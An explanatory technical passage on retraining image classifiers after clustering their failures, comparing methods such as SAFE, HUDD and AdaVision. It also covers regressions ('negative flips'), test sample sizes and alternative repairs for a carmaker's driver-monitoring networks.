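Retraining can start from the network's existing weights or from random ones. Fahmy and colleagues start from the existing weights in HUDD, and SAFE does the same. Starting from scratch can change the results a great deal even without new images. When Attaoui and colleagues repeated HPD's initial training ten times with different splits of the data, its accuracy ranged from 26% to 51%. An engineer who starts from scratch should also train a network from scratch on the old images alone, for comparison.

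The new images have little effect if the network trains for too few epochs, but it can memorise them if it trains for too many. Fahmy and colleagues trained the original networks for 10 to 13 epochs. The engineer can use a separate set of labelled images, not taken from the test set, to decide when to stop.

Another choice is whether to copy rare images, as HUDD does. For GD, copying turned 1,615 selected images into 4,192 and raised their share of the combined training set from 2.6% to 6.4%. Attaoui and colleagues describe SAFE's training set simply as the old images plus the selected ones.

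The engineer also has to decide how many times to repeat the retraining, because the random order of the images makes each run slightly different. Both SAFE and HUDD used ten runs. By Fahmy and colleagues' timings, one round of selection and retraining took about 3.5 minutes for OC (the open-or-closed-eye network), half an hour for HPD and ten hours for GD. Ten runs are practical for a network like HPD, but for GD they take more than four days on one machine.

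### Accuracy after retraining

Attaoui and colleagues compared SAFE with HUDD and two simpler methods, BL1 and BL2. Both simpler methods start with a random sample of the new images, the same number that HUDD selected, and label them. BL1 keeps only the images that the network gets wrong, while BL2 keeps them all. Both then copy images until the set is as large as HUDD's, which is also enlarged by copying.

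The table shows average accuracy over ten runs. The last two columns give the share of the original error rate that remains.

| Network | Before | SAFE | HUDD | BL1 (random, failures only) | BL2 (random) | Error left, SAFE | Error left, BL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD (gaze) | 95.95% | 96.74% | 96.23% | 95.23% | 95.80% | 80% | 104% |
| OC (eye open or closed) | 88.03% | 96.29% | 94.41% | 91.65% | 92.33% | 31% | 64% |
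| HPD (head pose) | 44.07% | 69.58% | 68.13% | 66.73% | 66.30% | 54% | 60% |
| FLD (face landmarks) | 44.99% | 79.17% | 75.23% | 72.02% | 73.83% | 38% | 48% |
| TS (traffic signs) | 81.65% | 93.47% | 93.03% | 92.63% | 92.73% | 36% | 40% |
| OD (eyeglasses) | 84.12% | 97.14% | 97.04% | 97.04% | 96.67% | 18% | 21% |

The calculation for HPD with SAFE is:

(100 − 69.58) / (100 − 44.07) = 30.42 / 55.93 ≈ 54%

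This figure makes it easier to compare networks with different starting points. HPD gained 25.5 percentage points and OD gained 13.0, but more than half of HPD's errors remained, compared with less than a fifth of OD's. The retrained HPD still gets about three images in ten wrong, so a carmaker could not use it.

SAFE gave the highest accuracy for all six networks. Its advantage over random images was clearest for OC, where it left about half as many failures. For GD, random images made the network slightly worse, while SAFE removed a fifth of the errors.

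For the other four networks, retraining with random images achieved most of the gain from SAFE: 84% for FLD, 87% for HPD, 94% for TS and 96% for OD. HPD failed on 1,580 test images before retraining, and its average accuracy afterwards corresponds to about 952 failures with random images and 859 with SAFE. The carmaker would therefore get most of the improvement by labelling random images. SAFE is still worth using if the carmaker has already collected the images, because selecting them takes only minutes and HPD had 10% fewer failures with SAFE than with random images.

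Attaoui and colleagues attribute the differences entirely to how each method selected its images. This is doubtful for FLD, because SAFE used 31% more labelled images than the other methods. For HPD, TS and OD, SAFE used fewer labelled images than the other methods, which makes its small lead more impressive.

Some of the figures are probably not from new experiments, because 16 of the 18 results for HUDD, BL1 and BL2 match Fahmy and colleagues' earlier paper to two decimal places. The exceptions are BL1's results for GD and OD, which the earlier paper gives as 95.77% and 96.63%. The earlier figures are more likely to be right, because the SAFE paper's text gives BL1's worst change as −0.18 points, which fits 95.77%. The text also gives HPD's gain as 26.16 points instead of 25.51 and OD's final accuracy as 97.30% instead of 97.14%. SAFE ranks first whichever figures are used.

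Both papers compare their 97% on the eyeglasses task with the 89% published for MODE, an older retraining method that needs the network's internals. But retraining on randomly selected images reached 96.67% in the same experiment, so most of the gap must come from differences in the training or the data, not from better image selection.

### Significance tests

The SAFE paper uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two sets of runs, to check whether SAFE's lead could be due to chance. SAFE was significantly better (p < 0.05) in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was the comparison with HUDD on OD, where SAFE reached 97.14% and HUDD 97.04% (p = 0.22).

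The paper also reports an effect size, the probability that a randomly chosen SAFE run beats a randomly chosen run of the other method, with ties counting as half. On OD, it was 0.66 against HUDD. On OC and FLD, it was 1 in every comparison, so every SAFE run beat every run of the other methods.

Even a small improvement can have an effect size of 1. SAFE also scored 1 against random images on traffic signs, where its lead was only 0.74 percentage points. The tests show that the lead is repeatable with the same network, new images and test set, but they can't show that it would hold for another supplier's network or, in HPD's case, another driver's face.

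### The missing control

None of these comparisons includes a network that continued training on the old images alone. The retrained networks have seen new images and have also trained for longer than the originals, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the new images.

Fahmy and colleagues reported that, for each of the six networks, one BL2 retraining took almost exactly as long as the initial training, for example about ten hours for GD and 25 minutes for HPD. Retraining started from the existing weights, so the retrained networks had probably received about twice as much training as the originals.

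Some of the original networks could also have improved on the old images, since OD was only 83.67% accurate on its own training set and OC 87.38%. Retraining raised OD's accuracy by about 13 points with every selection method, although SAFE added just 212 images to the 7,916 old ones. Further training on the old images could plausibly have produced much of that gain. It cannot explain SAFE's four-point lead over random images on OC, because both methods involved retraining.

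The control matters most for HPD and FLD, whose gains were the largest and are therefore the headline figures. Their new images showed two faces that the networks had never seen, and those faces could have helped no matter how the engineer selected the images.

The BL1 results complicate that explanation. HPD failed on an average of only 12.7 of the 481 random new images (2.6%), but on 56% of its test images. FLD failed on 7% of its random new images and 55% of its test images. Both networks therefore handled two unfamiliar faces well and a third badly. Something particular to the test face, or to how the simulator drew it, may have caused many of the failures. The figures also contradict HUDD's assumption, which SAFE shares in part, that the new images contain about as many failures as the test set.

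Even so, retraining HPD with those 12.7 images, each copied about 55 times, raised its accuracy by 22.66 points. The network may have learned something important about faces from these few images, or the extra epochs may have produced most of the gain. HPD was already 94.45% accurate on its training images, so it had less to learn from them than OD did, but small changes in its weights may still have had a large effect on its output for a single unfamiliar face.

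The control needs no new labels. The engineer starts from the same weights, trains for the same number of epochs and replaces the selected images with copies of randomly chosen old ones to keep the amount of training identical. If HPD reached 60% this way, the new images chosen by SAFE would account for only 9.6 of the 25.5 points gained, and random new images for 6.3. If HPD stayed at 44%, the new images would account for the whole gain.

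### AdaVision

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, tested retraining on failures that people had found themselves. Their tool, AdaVision, works as follows:

1. A person types a description, such as "banana on kitchen countertop".
2. The tool uses CLIP to find matching photographs in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with captions.
3. The person marks whether the network handles some of them correctly.
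4. The tool looks for more images like the failures, and the person refines the description.

This method finds failures using only the network's outputs, and participants also used it on Google's commercial object detector. Fixing the failures required access to the weights, so the retraining test used ViT-H/14, a large public classifier.

The researchers fine-tuned the network on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 weak groups involving bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on 600 ordinary photographs of the same six objects. The table shows accuracy on images not used for fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

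| Test images | Before | After ordinary images | After images from the weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 weak groups, from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The 30 weak groups, from Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Other weak groups with the same six objects | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| Similar scenes with other objects | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet as a whole | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

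Retraining on images from the weak groups left 32% of the original errors in those groups, while retraining on ordinary images left 64%. This is close to the result for OC, where SAFE left 31% and random images left 64%. In both experiments, untargeted images produced about half the gain of targeted ones.

AdaVision measures the repair more directly than SAFE's average accuracy does, because it tests the network on new images of the specific failures. Testing on Google images also makes it less likely that the gain came only from adapting to the style of LAION-5B.

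The improvement on other weak groups has two possible explanations. The network may have learned more about the six objects, or it may simply have become readier to answer "banana". To check for the second, the researchers tested similar scenes without the object, such as a microwave in a kitchen, because the network often mistook bananas on countertops for microwaves. Accuracy on these scenes did not fall, so a general bias towards the six answers is unlikely to explain much of the gain. (Another table in the paper gives the final figure as 91.2% instead of 91.9%, which is still about the same as before.)

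AdaVision's fine-tuning used no old images, yet accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same. The training used a small learning rate and only five steps. If a step means one batch of 16 images, the network saw at most 80 of the 600 images, so "step" may mean a pass through the whole set. Gao and colleagues warn that smaller models may forget more and suggest adding original data when training them. Five of the six SAFE networks use AlexNet, which is far smaller than AdaVision's ViT-H/14, so keeping their old images was a sensible precaution.

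The experiment covered six everyday objects and one round of testing. A carmaker would need a different source of images, since web collections are unlikely to contain many photographs from its cabin camera.

### More images and other repairs

Labelling more failures may add little after the first few hundred. *ProbeLLM*, which studies language models, reports gains up to about 150 to 200 training examples and smaller gains after that, possibly because many of the extra failures were redundant. General performance remained stable. In Zhang and colleagues' steering experiment, increasing the selected images from 50 to 200 raised the average gain only from 3.6 to 3.9 points when the old data stayed in the training set. The carmaker could therefore label HPD's images in stages, starting with 100, and stop when another batch no longer helps.

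Zhang and colleagues also retrained the network on one failure cluster at a time, which improved its performance on that cluster far more than on the others. So a cluster can be a useful target for retraining even if the engineer cannot explain it.

Retraining is the wrong repair for some faults. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) describes tests on image classifiers with deliberately planted faults. On a scale where 1 is a full repair, fine-tuning ResNet-50 achieved a median recovery of 0.04 when the input images were rotated and 0.18 when their red and blue channels were swapped. An AI agent that could edit the network's weights reached 0.95 and 1.00 respectively. The carmaker can't edit the weights, but it can check the camera's orientation and colour settings before paying anyone to label images.

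## Checking whether the failures are gone

HPD, the head-pose network, failed on 1,580 of its 2,825 test images before retraining with SAFE and on about 859 afterwards. That is 721 fewer failures, but retraining can also cause regressions, which are images that the network handled correctly before and gets wrong afterwards. The 721 is therefore a difference:

images fixed − images newly broken = 721

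Retraining fixed at least 721 images. If it also broke 100, it fixed 821, and 759 of the original failures remain. It could even have fixed all 1,580 original failures and broken 859 other images. Attaoui and colleagues don't report how many images retraining broke or each cluster's failure rate afterward, so their results can't show whether HPD still fails on faces with one eye hidden. The six failures with the head turned almost as far as it can go could all remain with almost no effect on accuracy.

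### Testing on the images that guided the repair

SAFE measures its gain on the same test set whose failures it used to choose new training images. This is less serious than training on the test set, but it can still exaggerate the gain. Suppose a turned head, a hand or long hair can hide a driver's eye, but in the test set only turned heads do. SAFE will select more images of turned heads, and the test failures may disappear while the network still fails when hair covers the eye.

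Attaoui and colleagues accept reusing the test set because their goal is higher accuracy on that set, which they assume to be representative. The reuse also affects their comparison with random selection, which doesn't use the test failures. Part of SAFE's three-point lead on HPD may therefore come from choosing images that suit this particular test set. A second test set not used in the clustering would show how much of the lead remains.

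### How many images an update breaks

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied regressions in image classifiers, which they called "negative flips". Their negative flip rate is the share of all test images that the old network gets right and the new one gets wrong. The table gives their ImageNet results for four kinds of update. The share of images fixed can be calculated from the other three figures.

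| Update | Error before | Error after | Newly broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Twice as many training images | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |
| Larger network (ResNet-18 to ResNet-50) | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Twice as many classes | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% | 3.70% |

Training the same network again fixed 21% of the old failures (6.39 / 30.24) but caused about as many new ones, so there was no overall improvement. An engineer who re-tested only the old failures would wrongly count that 21% as an improvement.

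Doubling the training images was a real improvement, but it still broke about four images for every nine it fixed. (The 3.98% may be a misprint, because a relative rate printed beside it fits about 3.3%.)

These figures allow a rough guess at the number of regressions for HPD. If the old and new networks made their errors independently, 44.07% × 30.42% of the test images would be regressions, or about 379. With twice as many training images, Yan and colleagues' networks had a fifth to a quarter of the regressions that independence would predict. At the same proportion, HPD would have 75 to 90 regressions and about 800 fixed images. HPD is a different kind of network with far more errors, so the true number could be well outside this range.

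Starting from the existing weights and keeping the old images, as SAFE does, should limit forgetting but may not prevent it. Yan and colleagues still found regressions when the new network started from the old one's weights. In one of their tests, regressions were more common on the training images than on the validation images, relative to the errors expected on each.

Retraining made one of Zhang and colleagues' steering networks worse. The network was already 98.41% accurate, so it had few failures to fix and many correct answers that retraining could undo. Retraining it on selected images together with the old ones lowered its accuracy by 1.4 to 1.5 points at every labelling budget from 50 to 200 images. On a test set with many sharp turns, the same kind of retraining lowered its accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points.

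The supplier can reduce regressions by changing how it trains the network. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, adds a penalty for each training image:

(α + β × c) × D

D measures how far the new network's scores are from the old network's, and c is 1 if the old network got the image right and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty is six times as heavy on images the old network got right. When the researchers trained the same network again, the penalty cut the newly broken images from 6.44% to 2.35% and barely changed the error rate.

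The method also prevents some repairs. In the test with twice as many training images, it reduced the share of newly broken images from 3.98% to 2.85%, but it also reduced the share of fixed images from 8.91% to about 6.5%, so the final error rate was more than a percentage point higher than without the method. Later work, such as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), looks for other ways to reduce regressions. The carmaker also can't rely on predicting which images will break. Yan and colleagues found that regressions tended to occur on images with uncertain predictions, but so many other images had equally uncertain predictions that uncertainty couldn't be used to identify the regressions.

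### Retraining on a single cluster

If each cluster of failures has its own cause, training on most of the images in one cluster should fix the rest of that cluster but do little for the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, used this idea to test whether clusters are distinct faults. They clustered the failures of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using VGG-16 features along with each image's true class and wrongly predicted class.

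For each of a network's ten largest clusters, the group retrained the network on the original training set plus 85% of that cluster. They then tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters, and repeated this five times with different random splits. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in their 2026 study, using three randomly chosen clusters per dataset. The original networks failed on every image in these clusters, so each percentage in the table is the share of failures that retraining fixed.

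| Study | Images | Fixed in the same cluster | Fixed in other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Road images for steering | 87% | 19% |

(The ten results for the 12-layer network average 64.6%, so the published 66.6% is probably a misprint.)

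These gaps are too large to come from random variation between training runs, and they are good evidence that failures in a cluster have something in common that training can change. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault. The fault counts in *CAFD* depend on the same assumption. The results don't firmly support this assumption, for several reasons.

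Neither study describes a control that retrained the network without the cluster's images. For the 12-layer network, the share of failures fixed in other clusters stayed between 27.1% and 28.6% whichever cluster the group trained on. Because this share varied so little, it probably reflects the extra training more than the choice of cluster. If so, the cluster's own images account for about 37 of the 65 percentage points.

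The average over all other clusters can also hide the fact that two clusters have the same cause. The 12-layer network had 187 clusters. If training on one of them fixed 70% of a second cluster and 28% of each of the others, the average would be 28.2%, only 0.2 points higher than if the second cluster had been like the rest. This matters because clustering often splits one cause across several clusters, as the tests with planted causes showed.

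Some of the held-out CIFAR-10 images may not have been new to the network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered failures from both the training and test sets, and training images made up 41% of the failures for one network and 61% for the other. They retrained on the whole original training set, which probably included some of the held-out 15%, unless they removed those images. They don't mention doing so in their description of the experiment.

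Accuracy on a cluster of cat images misclassified as dogs can improve simply because the retrained network predicts "cat" more often. The researchers didn't report how many dog images the network classified correctly before retraining but misclassified afterward.

A carmaker can learn more from this test by recording the result for each pair of clusters separately. If training on cluster A fixes most of cluster B, and vice versa, the two probably belong together. HPD has 24 clusters and takes about half an hour to retrain, so training on each cluster once would take 12 hours. Only someone who can retrain the network can run the test, and it only works for clusters with enough images, since a cluster of 15 has just two held-out images.

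### A protocol for checking each region

1. Before clustering, divide the failing images at random into an analysis part and a checking part. Keep all images of one person or one recording together, because near-identical frames would otherwise end up in both.
2. Cluster and inspect only the analysis part. Describe each failure region in words that someone else can apply, such as "right eye out of view".
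3. Collect fresh images that fit each description, without looking at the network's answers. Keep them out of the improvement set.
4. Write down the highest acceptable failure rate for each region.
5. Retrain at least five times. Also train the control without new images described in the previous section.
6. Run the old network and all the new ones on the fresh images. For each region, count the images fixed, still failing and newly broken. Do the same for ordinary images outside the regions.
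7. If a region misses its target and the team retrains again, collect another fresh set for the next check.

The failures set aside for checking show whether the repair extends to failures that weren't used to define the clusters, and whether some failures fit none of the descriptions. But splitting the failures leaves fewer to analyze. Dividing HPD's failures in half would leave about three of the six extreme head turns for the analysis. A carmaker with a simulator can put 80% of the failures into the analysis and generate as many new images as it needs.

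Step 6 requires only the network's final outputs, so the carmaker can do it even if the supplier does all the retraining. The average over five runs measures how well the retraining procedure works, but the car will contain only one of those networks. The team should pick that network using separate validation images and then report that network's counts on the fresh set.

### One region worked through

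All the numbers in this example are invented. A carmaker retrains a head-pose network because it often fails when the driver's right eye is hidden, then tests the retrained network on new images.

| Fresh images | Total | Failed before | Fixed | Still failing | Newly broken | Failed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right eye hidden | 400 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Frontal faces | 3,000 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 45 | 85 |

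In the hidden-eye region, the failure rate falls from 50% to 15.5%. The control network gets 45 of the 200 earlier failures right but gets 43 images wrong that were previously right, so its failure rate stays close to 50%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the new images.

Five retraining runs leave 55, 58, 62, 64 and 71 failures, so the result is fairly stable. The same 38 images fail in every run, and hair covers the driver's cheek in 30 of them. The original region has narrowed, and the narrower region needs its own images in the next round.

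On frontal faces, the failure rate rises from 2% to 2.8%. To see whether this could be chance, the engineer looks only at the 65 images whose result changed. If retraining made no real difference, each would be as likely to be fixed as broken, and a split as uneven as 45 to 20 would occur only about three times in a thousand. (This is McNemar's test.)

The small rise matters because frontal faces are so common. Suppose 1% of images on the road show a hidden right eye and the rest are frontal. In 10,000 images, hidden-eye failures fall from 50 to about 16, but frontal failures rise from 198 to about 281. The retrained network makes more errors overall, even though retraining removed more than two thirds of the hidden-eye failures. The carmaker may still prefer the retrained network if hidden-eye failures are much more dangerous, but it should weigh the extra frontal failures when it decides.

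### How many images without a failure are enough

Suppose the retrained network gets every fresh image in a region right. Whether this means much depends on the number of images. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent images all pass is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the engineer needs enough images that a network with a 1% rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

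0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

The smallest whole number is 299. Other limits follow in the same way.

| Failure rate to rule out | Images needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The test is strict enough that a network with a true failure rate of 0.5%, which meets the target, has a 78% chance of failing on at least one of the 299 images. The engineer can instead allow one failure in 473 images or two in 628, which support the same claim, but has to choose the plan in advance. If the engineer starts with 299 images and adds more after each failure until the network passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

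Testing many regions also increases the chance of a false pass. If ten regions each have a true failure rate of exactly 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes when each is tested on 299 images. To keep the overall risk at 5% for HPD's 24 clusters, the carmaker would need 615 images per cluster, or 14,760 in all.

The calculation assumes that each image is an independent random draw from the region as it occurs on the road. Video breaks this assumption badly, because 299 consecutive frames may show one driver for ten seconds. Several images of each driver cause a milder form of the same problem. With m images per driver, a common correction is:

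effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how strongly results for the same driver resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose a test uses 300 images, 30 from each of ten drivers. If ρ is 0.1, the images give as much information as about 77 independent ones, and a perfect score rules out only failure rates above 3.8%. If ρ is 1, the network either always works for a driver or always fails, so the images give only as much information as ten independent ones. A perfect score then can't rule out that the network fails for a quarter of all drivers.

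A simulator makes it easy to draw test images independently, but the measured failure rate applies only to the simulator's mix of angles and lighting. The labels must also be correct, since a 1% labelling error would produce about three apparent failures among 299 images. The result applies only to the region as described and the exact network tested, so the test has to be repeated after any further retraining.

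### Failures that return under other conditions

A retrained network can do well on the fresh images and still fail when something else changes. If HPD's test images all show the same face, as Fahmy and colleagues' account implies, the 721 fewer failures are evidence about only one simulated person. Testing whether the improvement extends to another driver would require a face that is not in the training set, the improvement set or the old test set.

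*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) distinguishes ordinary negative flips from "robustness negative flips", in which the updated network misclassifies a slightly manipulated image that the old one classified correctly. The new network may still classify the original image correctly, so a count of regressions on unaltered images would miss these failures.

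The carmaker can look for similar weaknesses by making darker, blurred and noisier copies of its fresh images. If 30 of 150 fixed images fail again at half the brightness, the repair works for only 120 of them in dim light. The carmaker should also run the old network on the altered copies to tell which weaknesses are new.

The software around the network can also bring failures back. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, the planted faults include a swapped colour order and wrongly converted weights, both of which can happen when someone moves a network to a new system. A network with such a fault still runs and gives plausible answers, but it loses anywhere from a few points of accuracy to nearly all of it. Comparing the network's outputs on a fixed set of images before and after each installation would catch many of these faults in minutes.

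### When a region persists

Two inexpensive checks help the carmaker decide what to do about a region that retraining hasn't fixed. One is to show people the failing images at the size the network receives and ask for the correct answer. If people can't answer correctly either, the images probably lack the necessary information, and more training won't supply it. The other is to plot the region's failure rate after each batch of new training images. A fall from 50% to 30% to 22% is a reason to continue. If the rate stays near 50% after 200 new images, the carmaker should spend its money elsewhere.

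**A different label set or architecture.** Adding a class, such as the missing ninth gaze direction, can cause new errors on the old ones. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of ImageNet classes from 500 to 1,000, 8% of the test images from the original 500 classes went from right to wrong. Adding one class to eight is a much smaller change, but the carmaker should still check all eight old directions.

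Changing the architecture may be worthwhile for the five SAFE networks that use AlexNet, an old design. Yan and colleagues found that replacing AlexNet with the much larger ResNet-152 reduced errors on ImageNet considerably, but about 3% of all the images went from being classified correctly to being misclassified. A larger network also needs more computing power in the car.

A second camera can capture the eye that the first one misses. If each camera's network fails on 15% of images in a region and the failures are independent, both fail on 2.25%. But darkness or sunglasses can affect both cameras at once, so the carmaker has to measure how often they fail together. It also needs a rule for what the car does when the two networks give different results.

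The car can ignore the head-pose estimate when an eye is hidden and use a safer fallback. The carmaker can add this rule outside the network, without access to its weights, but the rule requires a detector for hidden eyes. Suppose 1% of images show a hidden eye, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It then flags 288 of every 10,000 images, and 198 of those are false alarms.

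*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses this problem for models that work with both images and text. Its method, ReFrain, leaves the answering model unchanged and lets it either answer or abstain. ReFrain uses held-out groups of images to set the threshold for abstaining, based on how many originally correct answers it would lose. A carmaker could set its hidden-eye detector the same way, by first deciding how many good estimates it is willing to discard.

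The paper also describes earlier methods that keep the old model and choose between its answer and the new model's for each input. In the invented example, the car could use the retrained network for hidden eyes and the old one for frontal faces, which would avoid most of the 45 regressions. But the car would have to run both networks, and some images would go to the wrong one because of the detector's mistakes.

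The supplier, who has access to the weights, can look for the fault inside the network. Attaoui and colleagues describe two methods for doing this. AI-Lancet locates the neurons responsible for an error and changes or fine-tunes them. Apricot adjusts the weights for each failing image before retraining, but it improved accuracy by less than 2%.

The AI agent in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* repaired 123 of 162 faulted networks and left all 21 fault-free ones unchanged. It made a repair in 115 of the 124 runs where it diagnosed the fault correctly, and in none where its diagnosis was wrong. When the type of fault was known, an ordinary script did nearly as well as the agent, making 30 repairs out of 48 compared with 33.

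These faults had damaged networks that worked before, so the agent only had to undo the damage. Fixing a region that the network never learned is a different problem. The same paper cites work by Takehi and colleagues in which editing removed an obstacle but could not add a new ability. It also cites a benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz in which agents edited image classifiers on request, for example to fix a weak subgroup, and overall accuracy fell by three to four points. A supplier that edits HPD's weights should therefore have to pass the same check on fresh images as one that retrains it.
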